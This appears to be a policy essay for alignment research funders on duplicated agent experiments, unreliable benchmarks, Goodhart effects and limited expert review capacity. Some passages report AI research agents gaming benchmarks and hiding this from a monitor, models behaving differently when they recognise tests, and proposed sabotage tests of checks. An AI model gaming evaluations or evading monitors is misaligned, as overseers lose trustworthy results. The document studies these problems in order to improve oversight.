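Running more agents doesn't produce as many new ideas as the number of runs suggests. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an earlier study by Si and colleagues found that experts rated an AI agent's ideas as more novel than human ones, but that the agent often repeated itself. Scoring each idea separately can't detect the repetition, because a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still be versions of a few templates.

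*ResearchGym* (2026) gives an example from continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Agents produced four methods with different names, but all four trained a small set of added weights and penalised changes to whatever mattered for earlier tasks. More than 20 runs used this approach.

The difference between AI and human ideas can look much smaller across a whole research area. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how widely ideas were spread within each area: 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a gap of 7.5%. Comparing ideas from different language models gave 0.570, so on this measure mixing models closes only about a third of the gap.

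Two teams can also work on the same problem without duplicating each other's efforts, as AI models and human researchers did in *IdeaTaste*. A funder that rejects a proposal because someone else is working on the problem may therefore be rejecting a different solution.

### Giving agents different places to start

Wen and colleagues tested a simple remedy in Anthropic's April study. Besides the nine agents with different starting directions, they ran nine without any. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The researchers then measured the spread with Shannon entropy:

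H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits, while six in one family and three in another give 0.92.

The agents without directions soon crowded into a few families of methods, especially self-training. The agents with directions stayed spread out, improved faster and reached a higher final score. The comparison had only one team on each side, and the directions may have helped because they were good as well as different. Still, writing nine vague directions takes very little time, so even a small benefit would justify it to a funder.

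The detailed ideas that Claude wrote in advance, which worked less well than vague directions, also leaned heavily towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Prompts can also increase variety, but some reduce it. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) studied ideas for new products and found that using a separate session for each idea sharply reduced diversity. Launching many identical agents may have the same effect. An agent told to make its ideas bolder also produced less varied ones. Involving people in choosing the problems helped, but people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas.

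In a small pilot, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) gave Claude Haiku the profiles of 24 researchers in three areas and asked for one idea per researcher. The model produced 22 distinct ideas. The profiles already differed, so this doesn't contradict the other studies. The result suggests that a funder can get variety by giving agents different background material.

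### Registers of runs and failures

A shared register lets people and agents see what others have tried, but evidence from patents suggests that it would prevent only some repeats. According to Clancy, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15% when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of only once it had granted them.

Agents may use a register better than inventors use patent records. When Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to share findings, copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better than letting agents search a central database, because the agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to look for. The agents also recorded their failures automatically, which human researchers rarely do.

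The register should include the code and logs as well as the result, because a method may have failed due to a bad setting that another agent could fix. Negative results can also become outdated as models improve. Wen and colleagues found that some approaches mostly failed on small models but thought they might work on more capable ones.

Funders shouldn't pay much for each failure, though. In the simulation of priority races, large rewards for negative results also led scientists to use smaller samples. Collecting the logs automatically gives no one a reason to produce failures.

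### Registering a test before running it

Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis, a method and an analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends it for experiments on how AI agents behave, which include many alignment experiments. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have picked a combination to support almost any conclusion.

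Suppose a researcher tries ten independent versions of every test and reports a success if any version passes. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to 40%, and only 22% of the reported successes are real. If the researcher repeats each success once, with a version fixed in advance, and reports only those that pass again, that share rises to 82%.

Vaccaro's preregistration template covers the exact model, the full prompts, the rules for excluding answers and a history of earlier trials. She wants funders to consider requiring preregistration. One objection is that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. She replies that low cost makes it easier to keep trying until something works. Both points have some merit. Registering every run in a broad search would achieve little, but a funder should require preregistration for the repeat experiment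 that decides whether a method gets more money.

### When to let duplication happen

Checking for duplicates also costs money. It pays only if

cost of the check < chance of a repeat × share of repeats prevented × cost of the run

In Hill and Stein's data, about 5% of projects were in a late race. If the chance of an accidental repeat is also 5%, the most a funder should spend on checking each run is:

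| Cost of the run | If checking prevents 15% of repeats | If it prevents all of them |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.08 | $0.50 |
| $880 | $6.60 | $44 |
| $11,800 | $89 | $590 |
| $1 million | $7,500 | $50,000 |

The 5% and 15% figures come from structural biology and patents, so they are only rough guides for alignment. Every repeat also counts as a complete waste in these figures, but an accidental repeat by a different team can serve as a replication.

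If an expert spends even a few seconds checking whether a $10 run repeats earlier work, that time costs more than the check is likely to save. A funder should let agents repeat such runs and use automatic logs and different starting directions to limit the waste. For an $880 run, a check that catches every repeat is worth up to 18 minutes of an expert's time, but one that catches 15% of repeats is worth less than three. Before a $1 million training run, it makes sense to ask other labs what they have tried, including what failed.

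Duplication can also waste researchers' time. At $150 an hour, a year of a researcher's work costs about $270,000, so avoiding a 5% chance of unknowingly repeating someone else's work is worth up to $13,500. Before funding a year of conceptual work, a funder should spend a few hours finding out who else is working on the problem and whether they are using the same method.

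## Cheap experiments and unreliable measures

At about $10 a method, as in Anthropic's August study, $100,000 would pay for agents to test 10,000 ways of training a model. The funder could then back the method with the best benchmark score. That score is a proxy for how well the model behaves when people use it, which is what the funder cares about but is harder to measure. If the two are only loosely correlated, most of the 10,000 tests add very little.

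### What a bigger search adds

Suppose scores and true values both follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, and measure each in standard deviations from the average method. A method with score M then has a true value of

V = ρM + an error unrelated to M

The error averages zero at every score, so choosing the top scorer leaves only the first term. For the best of n methods,

expected true value = ρ × expected highest score among n

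The highest score rises slowly with n. It averages 1.54 for 10 methods, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The true value of the winner is therefore:

| Correlation (ρ) | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 |

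With ρ at 0.40, going from 100 tests to 10,000 raises the winner's value from 1.00 to 1.54. A funder could get the same result from 100 tests by raising ρ to 0.61. The 9,900 extra tests cost $99,000 at $10 each and $8.7 million at $880 each, so a better measure can be worth that much. The funder can also use the measure again in the next search.

### Drug discovery

Drug companies saw a similar fall in the cost of testing. During the 1980s and 1990s, new techniques let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Testing a library of compounds against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research per approved drug roughly doubled every nine years between 1950 and 2010, rising nearly a hundredfold.

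In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a model to explain how both could happen. Each candidate drug has a score on a laboratory test and a result in patients, and the two follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. A company takes forward only candidates that score above a threshold, and testing more of them lets it set the threshold higher. They calculated what share of the chosen candidates would succeed when good drugs are rare, such as one in 100 or one in 100,000. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 increased this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. When ρ was very low, extra testing barely increased it.

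The simple formula gives a similar answer. Going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 helps more than raising ρ by 0.1 only when ρ is above about 0.53.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry used up its best laboratory models. A model that predicts patients' responses well leads to a cure, so researchers stop needing it and move on to diseases with worse models. Scannell and Bosley's calculation shows that a modest fall in validity could have cancelled the gains in testing, and other shapes of curve often, though not always, gave similar results. But they had no historical record of ρ, so they couldn't show that this happened. New drugs also have to compete with the good ones already on sale.

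They also found that adding a second test can lower the success rate if it closely tracks the first test but barely tracks results in patients. Tests with unrelated errors are much more useful. If two benchmarks each have a ρ of 0.4 and their errors are independent, their average has a ρ of 0.53. Testing 100 methods on both benchmarks then works as well as testing 1,200 methods on only one.

### The winner's curse

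The winning score also exaggerates how good the winner is, because a method is more likely to come first if errors raised its score. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the same problem for any choice of the option with the best estimate. In the paper's example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85.

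The more methods a funder tests, the more the best score overstates that method's true value. Suppose each score is the true value plus random noise, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between score and true value, ρ, is 0.4. The best-scoring of 100 methods can be expected to score 6.3 above average and have a true value 1.0 above average. With 10,000 methods, those figures rise to 9.6 and 1.5. The funder sees an improvement of more than 3 points, of which about half a point is real.

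Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates before relying on them. Here that means multiplying the winning method's lead over the average by ρ², or 0.16. Retesting on new questions removes the error due to luck, but the method's score will stay inflated if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

AI agents can also exploit luck on purpose. In their August study, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a higher score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

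### Goodhart's law

So far ρ has stayed the same however hard anyone searches. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that it may not. People usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the measure contains noise, so choosing high scores also selects for noise. The winner's curse is an example.
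- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Refusing more dangerous requests may make a model safer, but one that refuses everything is useless.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Honest models may often admit uncertainty, yet training a model to say "I'm not sure" needn't make it honest.
- Adversarial: someone manipulates the measure. In Chen and colleagues' study, some agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data and tried to hide this from the monitor.

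More searching can be wasteful or even harmful, depending on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that if errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, that correlation turns negative. Their rough rule for such cases implies that a funder whose measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should select at least the top 49%. Their main results assume that the errors don't depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and still found a case where large errors made over-optimisation harmful.

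Suppose one method in a thousand exploits a loophole in a benchmark to get a perfect score, although it is no better than the average method, and ρ is 0.4 for the rest. With 100 tests, there is a 10% chance that at least one tested method exploits the loophole, and the winner is worth 0.91 on average. With 1,000 tests, the chance is 63% and the winner is worth 0.48. With 10,000 tests, the funder will almost certainly choose a method that exploits the loophole and gain nothing.

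AI training can go wrong in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes language models optimised against an imperfect automatic judge. As their scores from that judge kept rising, those from a better "gold" judge rose at first and then fell. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because it would only have slowed the rise in gold scores.

### What happens when agents optimise alignment benchmarks

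Chen and colleagues had their agents improve scores on several benchmarks at once, and the resulting methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen. When they used only one benchmark, a team working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse.

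They repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks. Each team improved its own benchmark, but the winning methods had almost no average effect on measures they weren't trained on. Many high-scoring methods just taught the model to refuse. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 43.1%.

Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the search added little. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four of the methods for prompt injection and four for deception. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, a prompt-injection method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 7.8, the median method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than a method near the middle. Four methods per fault are too few to show that the gains stop, but a funder should hesitate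 to pay for thousands more tests on the same benchmarks.

Other training results also carry over unevenly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on cases resembling a test of ethical dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved AI had an effect in situations close to the training material but none when models worked as agents. In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits, and seemingly unrelated behaviour also improved. A funder therefore can't assume that a gain will or won't carry over to other situations.

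### Whether safety benchmarks agree

Benchmarks that all measure how safe a model is should rank models similarly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents and found that three of them ranked the same 18 models, released in 2024 and 2025, very differently, with a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks.

The benchmarks cover different risks, so some disagreement is reasonable, but the scoring also caused problems. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that could do the task. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with results on a separate jailbreak test, after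 adjusting for models' general knowledge. Both measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, so a funder could treat either as some evidence of that willingness, but not of safety in general.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that 37 kinds of behaviour share a common factor, so models that do well on some tend to do well on others. But the study tested all 37 within one framework, and shared methods can make results look more alike. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks came from different teams, so they are a harder test of agreement.

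### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Benchmarks can agree with each other without predicting how a model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of prediction at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. Automatic graders measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates after release.

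For misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. That comparison covers only banned content, such as sexual material. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

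Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A funder therefore can't assume that ρ is 0.91 when choosing between training methods. The researchers predicted rates without seeing the outcome for only one model, GPT-5.4, and for that model the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated the rate of one fault by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

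Part of the advantage probably comes from realism. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it recognised at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes taking tasks from UK AI Security Institute staff's own use of a coding agent and running them in a test environment, to find out whether the task or the environment reveals the test.

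A test score also leaves out how often a situation arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common those requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Given the paper's estimates of how often people make such requests, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 queries of all kinds, and a request for sexual content about once in every 110.

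### The streetlight problem

If funders favour alignment projects that produce a score, they may be choosing work that is easy to measure over work that is more likely to solve the problem. Scannell and Bosley saw this problem in drug companies, where managers could easily report how many compounds they had tested but could only guess how well the tests predicted results in patients.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested for known risks with methods fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected, and only two looked for unforeseen risks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty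 to compare results.

Some important problems are also easy to measure. Agents can now make progress cheaply on deception and jailbreaks, for example. But as Chen and colleagues point out, agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and a fault that is minor today could become dangerous in a more capable model.

### Best judgement or the best measure

Cotton-Barratt thinks developers might be better at designing a sound training process than at measuring whether the resulting model is aligned. If so, optimising the best available measure could produce a worse model than following their best judgement about the process.

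He could be right even if the measure has no loopholes. If the process that developers trust is worth 1.2 on the scale used earlier, it would beat the best of 100 methods chosen with a ρ of 0.4, which is worth 1.00, but lose to the best of 10,000, which is worth 1.54, unless that search found a loophole. Experts have predicted experimental results poorly, but those studies mostly checked them against benchmarks or similar scores, so they can't show whether experts or benchmarks are better guides to real alignment.

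The main reply is that people can test and improve measures. OpenAI compared predictions with real use, learned how poor its usual prompts were, and now has a better method. Cotton-Barratt also wants better measures, and argues that cheap experiments make them more valuable. But a developer can check a measure only against failures that have happened. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. For risks like that, developers should keep a process they have good reason to trust, and use tests to look for problems instead of choosing whichever process scores highest.

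### What a funder could require

A funder could ask grantees to improve several benchmarks at once and keep another hidden. The hidden benchmark stops being a fair test once someone uses it to choose a winner, so a funder that runs many rounds will need new ones. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which leading methods to study further, which made their later audits the fairer test. The funder should also check how trivial strategies would score, such as refusing every request or calling everything unsafe.

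Before paying to develop a method further, the funder could require a trial on a larger model and set the passing score in advance. Chen and colleagues' methods kept their advantage on larger models, but a method from the April study lost its advantage when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. If the grantee claims that the method makes a product safer, the trial should include the tools, instructions and kinds of users the product will have. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that tests of a model by itself can't support such a claim.

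Someone other than the grantee should also audit the result, preferably with a different company's model. In the August study, one Claude model designed the methods and another ran and judged the audits, so they may have shared blind spots. Outside auditors rarely have access to a lab's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time. Its estimates of how often models misbehaved were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

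The funder can also use audits to estimate ρ, if they cover more than the winners. It could audit a random sample of methods from the whole leaderboard and compare the results with the methods' benchmark scores. If the true correlation is 0.4, auditing 50 methods would estimate it to within about 0.23, and auditing 200 to within about 0.12. A funder that finds a correlation near zero should stop buying tests on that benchmark, however cheap they are.

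## Checking results when there are more than people can read

A funder may run out of expert reading time before it runs out of money, because it can easily buy more tests but can't easily hire more experts to read the results. Suppose it has 600 hours of expert reading a year and checking one result properly takes ten hours. Its experts can then check 60 results a year, while agents could produce 1,000 in 40-hour runs for $880,000. Another 600 hours of reading would cost only $90,000 at $150 an hour, but the funder would have to find the readers in a field with perhaps 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers.

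Labs may already be producing more results than people can read. According to DeBardeleben, by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more.

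### More applications and more papers

Proposals are multiplying as well as results. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 research funders rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who collected the figures, think AI played a significant part. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* points out that other causes probably contributed too, and reports success rates as low as 2% in some calls of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

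The extra applications may also be harder to tell apart. An analysis of 5,700 confidential US proposals and 131,000 awards linked the use of language models to less original ideas that often repeated earlier projects (reported in Times Higher Education, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, 2026).

Some funders have tried to limit applications. NIH now accepts at most six a year from each lead researcher, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round (Almeida, 2026, *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*). NIH also refuses to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work, while the US National Science Foundation encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI (*The Rise of Large Language Models*, 2026). Rees and Wilsdon think a ban on AI use would probably be impossible to enforce. At the machine-learning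 conference ICML, 22.5% of the reviewers under a complete ban admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, began introducing eight measures in October 2026. Its staff will try rejecting some applications before expert review, and it will interview applicants for higher-risk awards. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

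If good writing no longer indicates a good idea, grant panels may rely more on applicants' track records and early data. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, warn that this favors people who have already had funding. They cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical scores, in which those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed one. They suggest small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work resolves. For a proposal that an agent can test, such a grant might cost $880.

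Machine-learning conferences, where much alignment research appears, have grown even faster than grant programmes. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that another conference, AAAI, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people.

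The 2026 ICLR conference had 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, 2026). For 2027 it received about 60,000 submissions, according to a post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026). To give each paper as many reviews as in 2026, the same reviewers would have to write about 13 each instead of four.

ICLR has responded by limiting each author to 20 papers. Only one of those may be a paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified author. Those that reached full review were about half as likely to be accepted as papers with an author on the committee, though many were excellent. The one-paper limit therefore saves reviewers' time but risks losing some good work from newcomers.

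### What happens when reviewers have twice as much work

The best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output of pull requests (proposed changes to code). By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

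| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and they simply approved the rest. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

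The company that He and colleagues studied did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so AI review may have been good enough for its purposes. But He and colleagues point out that counting undone changes misses many defects. It would be even less informative for alignment research, because if a bug makes a dangerous model look safe, the test still runs and nobody has a reason to undo the change.

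### What a good filter leaves for experts

AI can also do the first reading of research results. Suppose 50 of the funder's 1,000 results matter, and an AI screener correctly classifies 90% of those and 90% of the rest. It would pass 45 results that matter and 95 that don't. Experts who read all 140 would still discard about two-thirds of them.

With 600 hours, they can read only 60 of them. The table shows how many important results they would find with different screeners:

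| Screener | Results that pass | Of these, results that matter | Important results among 60 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 3 |
| Right about 90% of both kinds | 140 | 45 | 19 |
| Right about 99% of important results and 90% of others | 145 | 50 | 21 |
| Right about 90% of important results and 98% of others | 64 | 45 | 42 |

Improving the screener's judgement of unimportant results helps far more, because there are 19 of them for every important one. If an important result is worth $100,000, an hour of reading with the first screener produces about $3,200 of value, more than 20 times the expert's fee. Replacing the first screener with the last would add about $2.3 million of value over the same 600 hours.

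More experiments can make the problem worse. If agents produce 10,000 results and still only 50 matter, the 90% screener passes 1,040. The experts read 60 of those and find two or three important ones, no more than they would find by reading 60 of the original 1,000 at random.

These figures also assume that an expert always recognises an important result. Reviewers disagree about significance more than almost anything else, so the real figures would be lower.

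### Judging the work or the way someone produced it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes two ways to evaluate research. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the physics, which he calls output-focused evaluation. They can also consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through, which is process-focused evaluation.

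Most judgements combine the two. In another of his examples, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good one. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code reviewer who would catch an honest colleague's bugs might miss bugs hidden on purpose. Reading an agent's work as carefully as a colleague's may therefore give less assurance, unless the reader also has evidence about what the agent was trying to do.

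Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate much alignment research fairly well, because experiments produce data that others can test. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Relativity needed new concepts, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Alignment results that lack a clear test are hard to judge by reading. Researchers still disagree about which existing alignment work is good, and fields that depend on argument, such as philosophy, have a weak record of settling disagreements. Help from AI may not be enough. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate a new string theory paper, even after listening to AI systems debate it.

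Judging the process is also hard, because researchers have to use an AI's behaviour on work people can check to predict its behaviour on work nobody can check. They could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it also does well on harder ones that they can still mark. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to mark. But these results would be misleading if the model behaves well only where it expects someone to check. Tools that reveal a model's reasoning or aims would help, but researchers would first have to show that they work.

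Mistakes in alignment research can also do more harm than mistakes elsewhere. A lab can redo an ordinary training run that bad research has spoiled, but it may not get a second chance if bad research hides a flaw in the argument that a powerful model is safe.

### Ways to ration attention

**Random audits.** A funder could examine a few results at random and penalize failure heavily. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for labs, which resemble a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose an experiment or a change to a model's training, and the team responsible has to explain it without help from AI. The team must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but it doesn't have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the industry can. A team that fails must stop work on that contribution until it fixes the problem, and if failures are repeated,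 the unit's releases are suspended.

If a grantee submits 20 results and doesn't understand four of them, an auditor who picks two at random has a 37% chance of picking at least one of those four. That may be enough to make people careful if they would lose the rest of the grant by failing the audit. ICML used a similar penalty when it rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on AI (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Random audits are much worse at finding rare successes. If the experts spent all 600 hours on the 860 results that the 90% screener rejected, they would have a 30% chance of finding any of the five important ones.

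The funder could have agents repeat each experiment and show experts only the results that hold up. A repeat removes most false positives if its errors are independent of the first run's. A rerun costs $880 and ten hours of reading costs $1,500, so replication saves money only if it removes at least 59% of the results. It may be worthwhile at a lower rate if experts' time is scarcer than money. Replication tests only whether a result is correct, so it might not remove any of the 95 unimportant results that passed the screener. ICLR's chairs treat correctness and significance as separate questions, and consider significance entirely subjective.

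**Short standard reports.** Each result could come with one page that gives the main claim, the evidence for it, what failed and where to find the logs. Reading 140 of these pages at 15 minutes each would take 35 hours and leave enough time to check 56 results in full. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes BLAZE, a system that keeps a more detailed record linking each claim to its experiments, failed attempts, objections and human decisions. Yao, Xu and colleagues do not claim that BLAZE makes research more reliable.

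A standard format also lets software check simple facts, although people may still have to confirm the results. ICLR's software looked for references to papers that don't exist, but it flagged so many real references that at least three people examined every flagged submission.

A funder could wait a few years and award prizes to the results that other researchers turned out to need, instead of judging results as they arrive. It would have fewer candidates and better evidence about each. But the researchers would have to pay for the work first. If one result in 20 wins, the prize has to be at least $17,600 to cover the work when each attempt is an $880 run, and at least $5.4 million when each attempt takes a year of a researcher's time. Prizes therefore suit cheap agent experiments better than conceptual work, and they favour people who already have money.

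**AI reviewers with known error rates.** The Spanish funder La Caixa uses language models to flag weak proposals, which people quickly review before it rejects them, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that this has so far slightly reduced the number of reviews La Caixa needs.

UKRI plans to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions its reviewers made. The comparison will show how well AI imitates the reviewers, but the reviewers were often unreliable. To find out whether AI chooses better research, UKRI would also need to know how the projects turned out.

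An AI reviewer may give the same paper different scores on different attempts. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model gave identical scores over ten attempts for only 56.5% of papers. Ten identical scores is a strict standard, and a reviewer can be consistently wrong, so a funder should measure both kinds of error in the filter example. NeurIPS had the false-positive rate for software that detects AI-written text. Audits had put it below 0.1%, so when the software gave 273 of 969 position papers the highest possible score, fewer than one false alarm was expected.

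ICML also ran a randomised experiment on giving human reviewers limited AI help. Dudík reports almost no effect on papers' scores or the final decisions, although the reviews were 5.5–7% longer. Some reviewers who were barred from using AI used it anyway, so the experiment may understate the effect of AI help.

### When AI checkers make the same mistakes

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may share the blind spots of the AI researchers whose work they check. A second opinion from a similar model may then add little, as with repeat experiments. If a second 90% screener made errors independently of the first, it would cut the 140 results to about 50, of which about 40 would matter. If it made exactly the same errors, all 140 would pass again.

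Carlsmith suggests experiments that could show how serious the problem is. Researchers could keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data, then see whether people outside the field can use the model to reach the right answers. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch the mistakes with AI help. If a checker catches 90 of 100 planted mistakes, its true catch rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

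Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than the ones AI agents make in their own research. A funder should therefore keep a record of every error that experts find in agents' work and test AI checkers on them too. The experts would need to read some results that the checkers had approved, or the record would leave out mistakes that both the agents and the checkers miss. Bodkin and colleagues also mention a proposal for labs to tell an AI to sabotage experiments and see whether their usual checks catch the sabotage.

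If a checker from a different company caught most of these errors, that would largely answer the objection for similar experiments, but less so for conceptual work. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree about narrow questions, such as whether an objection is strong, so researchers could test AI checkers on those. But a checker could pass every such test and still miss a false assumption behind a whole research programme. Researchers have no known answers to test checkers against for that kind of mistake, so the funder should save some of its 600 hours for experts to look for it.

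## What funders and labs should pay for

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with cars and petrol, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. When agents make experiments cheap, a funder should spend more on complements to experiments and less on substitutes for them.

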